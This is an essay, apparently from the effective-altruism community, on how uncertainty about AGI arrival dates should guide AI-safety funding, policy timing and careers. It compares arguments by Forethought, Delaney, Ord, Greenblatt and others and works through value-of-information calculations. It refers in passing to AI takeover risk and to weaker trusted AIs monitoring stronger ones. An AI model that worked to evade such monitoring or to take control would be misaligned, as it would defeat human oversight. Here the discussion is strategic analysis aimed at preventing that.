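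The US Congress has moved more slowly. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had written, a variation on a federal bill called the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The scheme was therefore roughly right about Washington but left out the states, whose laws had become worth defending. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might reasonably put more effort into a state law than into a federal one.

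National policies can also be withdrawn before they do any good. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips that would have applied to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. A policy intended for AGI in 2035 has to last through at least two more presidential elections, so support from both parties matters more to someone who expects AGI later.

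Treaties usually take longer, though most of the time can go into preparation. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, but experts had begun discussing test detection in 1958. The scheme likewise advised anybody relying on large-scale cooperation on AI before 2030 to start building coalitions within the next few years.

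The table shows how long four pieces of work took and the chance that a similar effort starting now would finish before AGI, if the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant.

| Work | Time taken | 2-year median | 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for jailbreaks, from goal to completion | 7.5 months | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| California's AI law, from an earlier failed bill to signature | 20 months | 0.56 | 0.89 |
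| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 4.3 years | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Test Ban Treaty, from expert talks to signature | 5.1 years | 0.17 | 0.70 |

All four efforts succeeded, so the figures are optimistic for similar work. But governments might act much faster after a disaster. With a ten-year median, AGI's arrival date gives little reason to prefer one project to another. With a two-year median, a treaty would have to do almost five times as much good as the jailbreak project to be the better choice. It might well do so, because stopping a dangerous race would be worth far more than one improvement to one company's safeguards. This is why MIRI could turn from research to policy even though it thought time was short. A treaty that slowed AI development would also give every other project more time.

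Middle powers, countries that don't build the most advanced AI but have some influence over those that do, can act quickly or slowly. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023 and turned it into a permanent institute that November. The institute now tests the leading companies' models, and Anthropic's interpretability team has investigated an incident in one of its cybersecurity tests. A government that wants to help before 2030 could copy Britain's approach fairly quickly if the companies cooperate.

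Controlling chips is a slower option. The Dutch government could help enforce an agreement, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. But if governments want safety mechanisms built into the chips themselves, engineers have to develop them, lawmakers have to require them, and the new chips then take several years to replace the old ones. The scheme's forecast was that chip supply would become less concentrated after 2030, which would make such controls harder to enforce. That is a reason to start early, even for people who expect AGI late. Simpler measures, such as requiring companies to report large training runs, don't need new chips and could start much sooner.

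Under the scheme, funders with short timelines should also accept more risk, because they have less time to look for something better. They might, for example, back a fairly good project now instead of waiting two years for stronger founders. A critic was "extremely worried" by this advice and thought such gambles look good only to people who are far too confident about the date. The critic has a point about projects that could do serious harm, such as a campaign that turns a government against AI safety for a decade, but a grant that might merely achieve nothing is much easier to defend.

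The scheme's advice on public opinion now looks out of date. It gave a 60% chance that people who expect AGI before 2030 have more reason to avoid publicising its risks. The reasoning was that explaining why AI is dangerous requires explaining that it is powerful, so a public campaign might persuade governments to join the race. A novelist about to publish a book on the subject replied that the powerful people who might want AGI already knew about it, and that companies would become more careful only if the dangers were widely understood.

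The advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI, and ChatGPT soon ended that period. Campaigners now have to consider who will be in office when the most important decisions are made. If AGI comes in 2027, the current US administration will make them, and campaigners need to persuade people who already have power. If it comes in 2040, most of those people will have left office, and few of their successors will remember what campaigners said in 2025. A funder who expects AGI around 2040 might do better to help young officials learn about AI.

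## Which arrival dates to plan for

A campaigner who thinks AGI will probably arrive around 2040 might still be right to spend this year lobbying the current US administration, because their work could do far more good if AGI arrived early, even if that is unlikely. A date's weight in a plan should be its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good an extra unit of money or work does if AGI arrives then.

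Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 30% chance and late arrival a 70% chance. The expected value of a dollar spent preparing for either scenario is the scenario's probability times the dollar's leverage in it. Preparing for early arrival is therefore the better use of the next dollar only if leverage is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as high as it is for late arrival. If early arrival had only a 10% chance, leverage would have to be more than nine times as high. At 50%, any advantage in leverage would be enough.

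### The case for planning around early arrival

If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to prepare for it, so each person's work counts for more. A field of constant size does six times as much work in twelve years as in two. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, as Cotton-Barratt assumed in 2015, an extra month of work raises that chance six times as much when AGI is two years away as when it is twelve. That ratio is well above the 2.3 the funder needs, and it is higher still if the field is growing.

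Early AGI is also probably more dangerous, because developers will have had less time to learn how to control it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if AGI comes early and 10% if it comes late. A project that removes a twentieth of the risk then lowers it by 2 percentage points in the early case and 0.5 in the late one. But multiplying this fourfold advantage by the sixfold one would partly double-count the lack of preparation, which is one reason early AGI is dangerous.

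People also know more about the world in which an early AGI would arrive. They can name the companies likely to build it and the officials likely to be in office, and they can run experiments on models similar to it. Cotton-Barratt asked five colleagues how relevant today's work would be to early AI compared with late AI. Their answers ranged from half to three times as relevant, so this advantage is probably smaller than the others.

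He also suspected that people would avoid planning for early AI for a bad reason, the fear of looking foolish. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will probably look foolish afterwards, because when an event doesn't happen, people tend to think it never could have. He tentatively concluded that the field might be neglecting early AI.

### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that the usual case for planning for early dates leaves out several advantages of planning for later ones. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

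If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it. Better software will probably drive a fast takeoff, at a time when few industries outside software use much AI and no binding international agreement covers it. The AI safety community will be rich from its investments in AI companies, but it won't have time to spend most of the money well.

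By the end of 2035, China might be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leading American AI companies. Governments and businesses will have had almost a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. MacAskill and Taylor think China and the United States are about equally likely to lead by the end of 2045. They expect a slower takeoff if AGI arrives around then, perhaps slow enough for people to put large numbers of human-level AIs to work on safety.

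If AGI arrives later, the field will have more money and people. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between 2.1 and 6 times as large. This improves the world's chances, but it doesn't necessarily give any one person more leverage. If returns to effort are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, a person's leverage depends on their share of the total effort. A researcher who becomes three times as productive in eight years would gain leverage if the total effort doubled, but lose half their leverage if it grew sixfold. MacAskill and Taylor accept that governments and other donors will probably do more about takeover risk if they have longer, which leaves fewer great opportunities for everyone else.

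Better strategic understanding is a more convincing advantage. Researchers have only recently analysed some plausible threats in depth, including AI-assisted coups. With another decade, they might find much better ways to prevent them, and advances in other sciences could help too.

An early intelligence explosion is likely to be a fast one. AI could speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories, and software is the fastest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate. If each improvement in AI turns out to be difficult, AGI will come later and takeoff will also be slower. A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and lets people use weaker AIs they trust to monitor stronger ones. But the link between late AGI and slow takeoff is only a tendency. AGI could also come late because developers were waiting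 for one missing idea, and takeoff could then be very fast.

### The value of preventing a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor's most original point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if people would go on to use the future well. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. To estimate that value, they consider what else would have to go right for the future to be close to the best possible.

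The table shows Taylor's estimates, with MacAskill's in brackets. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone well. The last row is the product of the others.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% (80.1%) | 80% (86.5%) | 75% (80.1%) |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% (98.5%) | 96% (97%) | 95% (95.5%) |
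| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% (16%) | 65% (19.5%) | 55% (13.7%) |
| They think well about their values and bargain successfully with others | 50% (34.5%) | 55% (41.6%) | 40% (40.1%) |
| Product | 0.21 (0.044) | 0.27 (0.068) | 0.16 (0.042) |

(For 2045, Forethought reports products of 0.14 and 0.043, which differ slightly from what the inputs give.)

MacAskill and Taylor both find that preventing a takeover is worth most if AGI arrives in 2035. Taylor puts its value at about 1.3 times that in 2027, and MacAskill at about 1.5 times. If the two dates were equally likely, someone who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 should plan for 2027 only if they could lower it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that year. The value declines after 2035 mainly because MacAskill and Taylor expect China to have more influence, and they think authoritarian rule makes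 a very good future less likely.

These numbers are weak evidence. On the first two rows alone, 2035 is only about 4 to 6% better than 2027, so almost all of the difference comes from the two rows about values and bargaining. Taylor calls those figures "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of the last row. They concede that 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. Their estimate for 2045 also depends on forecasting the politics of two countries nearly twenty years ahead.

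Even if the numbers are right, a factor of 1.5 is small compared with the advantage that planning for early dates could have because so few people do it. MacAskill and Taylor accept this for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately, and advise them to focus on the early end of a two-to-ten-year range. They think funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. Coefficient Giving has shown that a funder can approve a large grant within days, but its grantees still need time to hire people.

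MacAskill and Taylor give different advice for work that would improve the future after people have avoided a takeover, such as preventing coups. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, so it is worth more at dates when a takeover is less likely. They tentatively suggest planning for 2045. They concede that the safety community may have less influence by then, since many of its members now work for or with the leading companies and would find it harder to influence a government project, particularly one in China. With a takeover risk of 40% at the early date and 10% at the late one, the work would be worth 1.5 times as much at the late date (0.9/0.6). Losing a third of the community's influence would cancel that advantage.

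MacAskill and Taylor also give a reason to doubt that early AGI is more dangerous. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's models, which learn from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of human values. That understanding may make them easier to align than a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. MacAskill and Taylor still think the risk is higher if AGI comes early, but this could reduce the difference in risk between early and late arrival.

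### Delaney's considerations

*What timelines to act on* (Oscar Delaney, 2026) lists four reasons to plan for early dates and five to plan for later ones. Delaney had commented on a draft of Forethought's note, so the reasons in the two pieces aren't fully independent.

Two familiar reasons to plan for early dates are that few people are preparing for them and that the near future is easier to predict. Delaney adds that people can switch more easily from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round. Somebody who prepared for 2028 still has time to make a new plan if AGI doesn't come by 2030, but somebody who prepared for 2040 can't recover the lost years if it comes in 2028. The exception is work such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

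Delaney's fourth reason is that most of the danger may come from early AGI. Suppose, for the funder who gives early AGI a 30% chance, that early AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and late AGI a 5% risk. The total risk is then 12.5%, and 72% of it comes from early AGI, even though AGI is more likely to arrive late.

There are also reasons to plan for later dates. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later in their careers. Some work, including certain international agreements, has to go through many steps in order. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules, later administrations may be more open to them. Delaney also agrees with Forethought that the best futures may be easier to reach if AGI arrives later, but shares its worry that autocracies might lead AI development by then.

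Delaney's last reason for planning for later dates applies to people who think catastrophe is very likely. If humanity has almost no chance of surviving an early AGI, most of the futures in which it survives are ones where AGI comes late, and those may be the only ones worth working on. This argument and the argument that most of the danger is early can both follow from the same model, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose each unit of work raises the odds of success by the same proportion. The gain in the chance of success is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without the work. Work helps most when success is about as likely as failure, and very little when either is almost certain.

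| View | Success if early | Success if late | Leverage, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately worried | 60% | 90% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Very pessimistic | 2% | 30% | 1 to 11 |

With a 30% chance of early arrival, the moderately worried person should slightly favour early dates, and the pessimist should plan almost entirely for late ones. MIRI's leaders are pessimists in this sense. They expect AGI fairly soon, but their preference for making people smarter before attempting alignment fits the model. A pessimist could also try to delay AGI by campaigning for a halt.

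Delaney thinks the reasons to plan for early dates are slightly stronger overall and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, that date is just over halfway to the median, so someone with a ten-year median would plan for AGI in about five years. Delaney does not base the 30% figure on a calculation and offers the rule as a simplification, saying that in theory people should weigh the effect of their actions at every possible arrival date.

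### A portfolio across dates

Choosing a percentile still gives a planner only one date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, first posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that planning around one date is a mistake for the community as a whole. He asks what a good plan looks like when the uncertainty won't be resolved in time.

Ord uses American presidential terms to show the problem with planning only for the most likely arrival date. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but anyone who planned only for it would have had a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date suits them, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local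 volcano will erupt next year.

He agrees that planners should give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do much more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he says it is hard to be sure without knowing what everyone is doing.

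Preparing for later dates means planning for a changed world as well as choosing slow projects. If transformative AI comes in 2035, a different president will be in office, today's leading companies may have failed, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord concludes that people should be more open to plans that couldn't work today and less keen on plans that depend on current politics. He also advises them not to give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now, or to make claims that will discredit them if AGI is late.

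Ord favors slow projects because they can grow. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have large effects, but Ord chose two that succeeded. A funder would also need to know how many similar attempts failed.

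In a later interview, published in August as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord granted that work aimed at early dates has special advantages. But he rejected the advice that everyone should stick to work with quick results, because a slow project that would do 10 or 100 times as much good is easily worth the risk of finishing too late. For example, he thought trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AGI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if AGI were ten years away.

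### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most direct reply to Ord's essay on the Forum. Greenblatt agreed with Ord's apparent thesis and many of his points, but thought that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on short timelines. The reply is based on claims about leverage, probability, and how well work done for one date carries over to another.

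Greenblatt accepts the three usual reasons for thinking that work aimed at early AGI has more leverage: early AGI is more neglected, riskier and easier to prepare for. He adds that people who plan for the near future think more concretely and practically, which he expects to help them avoid some biases. This is plausible but hard to measure, and urgency can also make people careless.

Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gives transformative AI, a somewhat more demanding milestone, about a 20% chance within five years. By the probability-times-leverage rule, Greenblatt should plan for the next five years if leverage is any higher in that period than afterward, whereas Ord should do so only if it is more than four times as high. If both thought it was twice as high, they would reach opposite conclusions.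 They also disagree about how far to defer to other people. Ord's distribution is broad largely because he respects experts who disagree with him, but Greenblatt thinks deferring to them would make his own only a little wider and later.

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AGI is late, and thinks work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI is early. This difference could matter even more. Suppose the funder who sees a 30% chance of early arrival can back an early project that does 1.5 units of good if AGI comes early, or a late project that does 1 unit if it comes late. Counting only these benefits, the late project does more expected good, 0.7 units against 0.45. But if the early project also does at least 0.36 units of good when AGI comes late, the early project is better. Much technical safety work probably does that much, and Forethought agrees that such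 work builds a research community that can later turn to other problems.

Some work planned for early AGI could do harm if AGI arrives late, though. A campaign that told the public to expect disaster by 2028 might leave its organisers with little credibility in 2035, when they would need it. Greenblatt acknowledges that people who focus on early dates should consider such effects, but doesn't think they are usually large.

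Greenblatt takes Forethought's counterargument most seriously. It holds that perhaps much of the field should be improving the futures in which people keep control, and that this work may have more leverage at later dates. He doubted both claims but was very uncertain. He also doesn't want the field to give up slow investments altogether, and has argued elsewhere that building a community of people who care about the long-term future gets too little effort. His reply is therefore compatible with a mixed portfolio, though one with more early work than Ord would choose.

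### One person's plan and the field's

A field can prepare for several dates without each of its members doing so. Suppose an employee of an AI company can do 5 units of work a year to prepare for early AGI or 1 to prepare for late AGI, and a student can do 1 for early AGI or 2 for late AGI. If both split their time equally between the two, they produce 3 units of early work and 1.5 of late work. If the employee works only on early AGI and the student only on late AGI, they produce 5 units of early work and 2 of late work. Delaney makes the same point about careers, arguing that staff at AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very early dates and school pupils on later ones, even if they all have the same timeline estimate.

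How many people the field should assign to each arrival date depends on how much work others will do later. Suppose that if AGI comes early, only this year's work will be done in time, and if it comes late, there will also be time for later work equal to *R* times this year's. If returns are logarithmic and the chance of early arrival is 30%, the best share of this year's effort to spend on early AGI is 0.3 × (1 + *R*). That share is 30% if there will be no later work and 60% if later work will equal this year's. If *R* is above about 2.3, all of this year's effort should go to early AGI, even though AGI has a 70% chance of arriving late.

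This is a strong argument for Greenblatt's side, but it assumes that the work needed for late AGI can wait. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate can't wait, and neither can building a field like AI governance, where later work is possible only because somebody started early. A sensible portfolio would therefore spend heavily on preparing for early AGI while protecting long-term projects that can't be started later. Cotton-Barratt likewise favoured separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy for both.

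The best use of the next dollar also changes as other people follow the same reasoning. If every researcher independently decides that early dates deserve more attention, the field may move too far towards them, and the next person would then do more good by preparing for late AGI. Ord told Wiblin that it is fine for an individual to choose one date, but he thinks it is a mistake to act as though that date were certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

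Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a post from June 2026, works through one such personal choice. A person could start an entry-level policy job now, or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. The post focuses on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, many of which could come after AGI, rather than treating AGI as a deadline. In a conversation with the post's author, Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later.

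On those figures, the degree is worthwhile, because the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 40% of 45 points, or 18. But the author also thinks work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. Multiplying by these factors and rescaling to 100% gives the four periods weights of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gives up 44 points and gains 40% of 43, or about 17, so the degree is no longer worthwhile.

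The degree isn't worthwhile if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so the threefold figure could be far too high without changing the answer. If the threefold figure is right, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even. The leverage figures are roughly adapted from Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, and the author says they may be totally wrong. The author is on leave from a master's degree and will probably not go back, but doesn't claim that nobody should take one.

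### Evidence about leverage

Nobody seems to know how much of the field's effort goes to work aimed at each arrival date. Delaney suggests finding out, Ord can't say whether the community is hedging or betting, and Multiplier leaves open whether the current split is far from what its own weights imply. Researchers could start by asking organisations when they expect each project to be useful and how much it costs. If 80% of spending turned out to be useful only before 2030, the case for moving more money to work aimed at early dates would be much weaker.

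Past projects could show how well work planned for an early arrival of AGI holds its value if AGI comes later. A researcher might list everything a funder supported in 2016, record when each project was meant to be useful, and ask people working on AI safety today which results they rely on. The list would have to include the failures that Ord's examples leave out. If projects planned for an early arrival proved as useful ten years later as those planned for a late one, that would strongly support Greenblatt's claim.

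It would also help to track how fast governments, companies and donors are getting involved in AI safety. Planning for early dates has more leverage largely because people expect these groups to do far more later. If public spending on AI safety rose quickly while the independent field grew slowly, each independent researcher would matter less every year. If outside interest faded, an important reason to plan for early dates would disappear.

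Some of the disagreement will probably outlast any such study. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a future led by China would be worse than one led by the United States, or how likely humanity is to survive an early AGI. People can still estimate the leverage of particular projects, and those estimates are easier to check than a single estimate for a whole period. A reader of Delaney's post proposed a grid that rates each project's leverage as high, medium or low for each arrival date. A project that rated highly for every date would be a good choice for a funder who can't decide between Ord and Greenblatt.

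## What a better forecast is worth

A funder can believe that the date of AGI matters and still be right not to pay for another forecast. A forecast is worth buying only if it might change a decision and costs less than the expected gain from deciding better. Economists call that expected gain the value of information.

The earlier example of a fast project and a slow one shows how to calculate what a better forecast is worth. Suppose a funder thinks a ten-year median and a thirty-year median are equally likely to be right. If the slow project has an eight-year lead time, its expected value is 1.7 units under the ten-year median and 2.5 under the thirty-year one. The fast project's value is 1 unit under both. The slow project is the better choice either way, so learning which median is right is worth nothing to the funder.

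With a twenty-year lead time, the slow project is worth 0.75 units if the ten-year median is right and 1.89 otherwise, an average of 1.32. A funder who knows nothing more should choose it. A funder who learned that the ten-year median was right would switch to the fast project and get 1 unit instead of 0.75. Knowing which median is right therefore raises the expected result to (1 + 1.89)/2, or 1.445 units, so the value of information is about 0.125 units. If results are proportional to spending, the funder could spend almost 9% of its budget to learn this and still break even.

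No real study can establish for certain which median is right. One that picks the right median nine times in ten is worth 0.068 units, about half as much as one that is always right. One that is right less than 78% of the time is worth nothing, because the slow project would remain the better choice even if the study's answer was ten years. Yudkowsky doubts that anybody can forecast AGI well enough to be informative. If he is right, a funder could agree that the date matters and still sensibly refuse to pay for estimates of it.

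Small corrections to a forecast are also worth very little. Suppose the slow project has an eight-year lead time and the funder can't tell whether the median is five years or seven. The slow project is worth 0.99 units if the median is five years and 1.36 if it is seven. The best choice changes, but knowing the median adds only 0.005 units. A small correction can change the best choice only when the options are almost equally good, and then choosing wrongly loses little value.

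An extension of Cook and Corlouer's spending model gives a similar result. Small changes in a funder's confidence in short timelines have little effect on its best spending plan. A funder that switches from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changes its spending to match, does 40% better by the model's measure. A funder that makes the opposite switch does 20% better. Both gains are for a funder that was almost sure of the wrong timelines, so a less confident funder should expect a forecast to help less.

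### Brundage's doubts and Shulman's exceptions

Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, thought the field might be spending too much effort on forecasting when AGI will arrive. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022), he guessed that people had already spent at least dozens of working years on this, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He thought some of that work had been valuable but expected much less from further work.

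Brundage's most interesting evidence was a forecast that came true. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. The forecast didn't help them prepare very much, because they still had to study each system's risks, some of which he thought nobody could have anticipated, and persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. But Brundage worked inside a company building these systems and could respond as they appeared, whereas a funder starting a ten-year programme has to commit much earlier.

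Brundage also thought most of what needed doing was the same for any reasonable range of dates. His list included better risk assessment, serious regulation, basic safety research, and getting competent people into companies and governments. But he accepted that AGI in one year would call for different actions from AGI in 100 years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied in a comment on the post that some projects could use up nearly all of effective altruism's money. If such a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of AGI by then doubles how much a funder should be willing to pay. He said AI companies, chip production and American political campaigns could absorb billions of dollars a year. Another commenter took him to mean something like buying most of the new high-end chips. Brundage conceded that funding a company or buying computing power might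 depend more on when AGI arrives than the policy work he had in mind does, and said he would probably mention such spending as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

As described earlier, Wentworth said that buying chips or chip companies would be worth considering only if AGI were about five years away or less. The price may well rule it out. But suppose a purchase does 6 units of good if AGI arrives within five years and none otherwise, and the same money would do 1 unit elsewhere. The purchase is then worth 1.76 units with a ten-year median and 0.65 with a thirty-year one. For the funder who can't choose between those medians, finding out which is right is worth 0.17 units. If the purchase costs a billion dollars, that information is worth as much as $170 million of ordinary grants, which would pay for a great deal of forecasting.

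The figure of 6 is invented, and the answer depends on it. The funder should not buy under either median if the figure is below about 3.4, and should buy under both if it is above about 9.2. In both cases the forecast is worth nothing because it would not change the decision. Shulman's argument is strongest for expensive projects that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

A reader who thought even less of timeline research than Brundage did said it had been useful to learn whether AGI had a 1% or a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, but that it mattered much less whether the chance by 2050 was one third or two thirds. The comparison of the two projects supports this, since in 2022 the twenty-year project would have been better than the fast one at either figure if the yearly chance was constant. Someone else then asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by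 2027, which is large enough to make the fast project the better choice.

Brundage said he would reconsider if people could show him several cases where timeline research had sensibly changed somebody's plans. Coefficient Giving has since closed a request for proposals partly because it expected AGI sooner, but its reasons for the earlier date, such as the rise of coding agents, were easy to notice without a forecasting model. A better example is Jurkovic's advice to campaign for a pause, mainly by pressing AI companies or the Californian government, which rests largely on METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress. Following it would be a large change of plan, though Jurkovic says that most of the people it is meant for haven't done so.

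### From 2050 to 2032

Kokotajlo had raised the same doubt about his own work in January 2021, in Cotra's online *AMA* (Cotra, 2021). His median was then about 2032. He asked how useful it would be for him to study timelines. He sometimes thought that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would change little, because people mostly chose their work by what suited them, what others were neglecting and where they could make progress. But he also felt that anyone who believed one date when the other was true would probably make big strategic mistakes.

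Cotra answered that the difference was "a big deal" and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She said it might have surprisingly little effect on many people's careers, but thought many others, especially those just starting out, should change their plans substantially. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later made a similar argument about the difference between 2030 and 2050, reasoning that the field was short of researchers' time and attention rather than money.

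In early 2021, those medians were about 11 and 29 years away, close to the two medians in the worked example. Kokotajlo's doubt is right for the eight-year project, which is the better choice with either median, but Cotra's answer is right for the twenty-year project.

She also explained why better forecasts are hard to produce. Some disagreements come from missing facts, such as how fast computer hardware is improving, and a solid study can settle them. Others come from a model that leaves something out, and a better model will often persuade people. But she thought most large, lasting disagreements came from differing intuitions about how much weight to give each consideration. Changing those intuitions takes long conversations, and what convinces one person may not convince another. She suspected that effective altruists put too little work into facts and models because they thought the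 real disagreement was about intuitions.

Her own forecast supports her. She and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly in their intuitions, but the largest error in her report was a factual one about how fast algorithms improve. A few more months of research on that question in 2020 might have been worth more to Open Philanthropy than more debate about brains and evolution.

New measurements have also changed Kokotajlo's recent forecasts more than new forecasting models have. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, mostly because of new test results and the quality of the latest AI models. An "automated coder" is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the team had added two ways of estimating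 the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), their dates hardly changed, but they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. A funder who wants better forecasts might therefore do more good by paying for measurements than for more modelling.

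Forecasts are also becoming much cheaper. A team of expert human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how well AI does on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones about how one event would change the chance of another. Funders often need answers to conditional questions because they want to know what a grant would change.

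### "Enough about AI timelines"

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), she argued that people had known for at least two years that catastrophe was too likely and too close, and that they should now work on solutions. She thought a project that every new forecast could disrupt was probably not worth doing.

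Elmore had watched people abandon projects whose impact would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They treated the median forecast as a deadline, forgetting that a project can do good before it peaks and that AGI may well arrive after the median. These mistakes come from misusing forecasts, and explaining the whole distribution more clearly would correct them just as effectively as not discussing forecasts would.

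A commenter called tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median, but listed five decisions that depend on when people will make the most important choices about AI:

- which political strategy to follow, since the current US administration may or may not be in office
- how much to spend on public communication, which works only if decision-makers remember it
- whether to go to graduate school
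- when philanthropists should spend their money
- how much to invest in technical research on models like today's

Most of these decisions need only a rough date. Neel Nanda commented on Elmore's post that whether AGI is 2, 5, 20 or many more years away matters for decisions, but that finer distinctions often don't. David Manheim thought that whether it is 5 or 7 years away made no difference to which policies the world needs, though it might matter politically. Another commenter, OscarD, gave the example that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American party has more reason to choose the Republicans if AGI is likely before January 2029. A two-year shift in the forecast can matter here because it moves a lot of probability from one presidential term to the next.

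The question also applies to Elmore's own campaign. A reader asked her about Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. She answered that trying to time the push was too clever, and that a campaign gains influence as more people hear about it. If she is right, campaigners should start now regardless of when AGI is due. But if campaigns use up politicians' patience, campaigners need a forecast to judge when to push. The commenter calebp added that even a pause campaign has to decide how fast to spend its money and what to prepare before a frightening accident occurs.

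### Forecasts as persuasion

Forecasts can also draw new people into AI safety. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov guessed that people discuss timelines so much because the answer determines whether many of them work on the problem at all. There are far more such people than alignment researchers choosing between projects. He wrote that a clear, careful model showing that AGI could come soon is a good way to convince them.

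In 2022 Brundage thought that surveys, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several government reports had already made AGI respectable, and that slightly better evidence wouldn't persuade the people who remained unconvinced. In 2025 tlevin disagreed, because most of the people who might take the most important actions still didn't expect dramatic changes within the decade. Benjamin Todd said he wrote about short timelines for this audience. Elmore wanted to reach these people too, but thought forecasts led people to panic or quibble over numbers.

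A persuasive forecast might also convince investors that AGI is near and lead them to rush to fund the race, as the commenter titotal feared. Ben West, who had the same worry before publishing a paper on the subject, replied that this didn't seem to have happened. The venture capitalists he described mostly couldn't afford to invest in the largest AI companies and looked for start-ups that build on existing models. West admitted that the people who contacted him might not be typical, so his reply is only mildly reassuring.

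Forecasts that seem wrong can also damage reputations. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by some date should expect to look foolish seven times in ten, even if the 30% is right. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median, but newspapers still confused the two a few weeks later. A sceptic's essay, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, warns that a crash in AI investment could make talk of imminent AGI less credible and damage effective altruism's reputation.

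However, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters with the best records on geopolitics were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months of progress can't show who is right about AGI itself, but forecasters who expected little progress have so far made larger errors.

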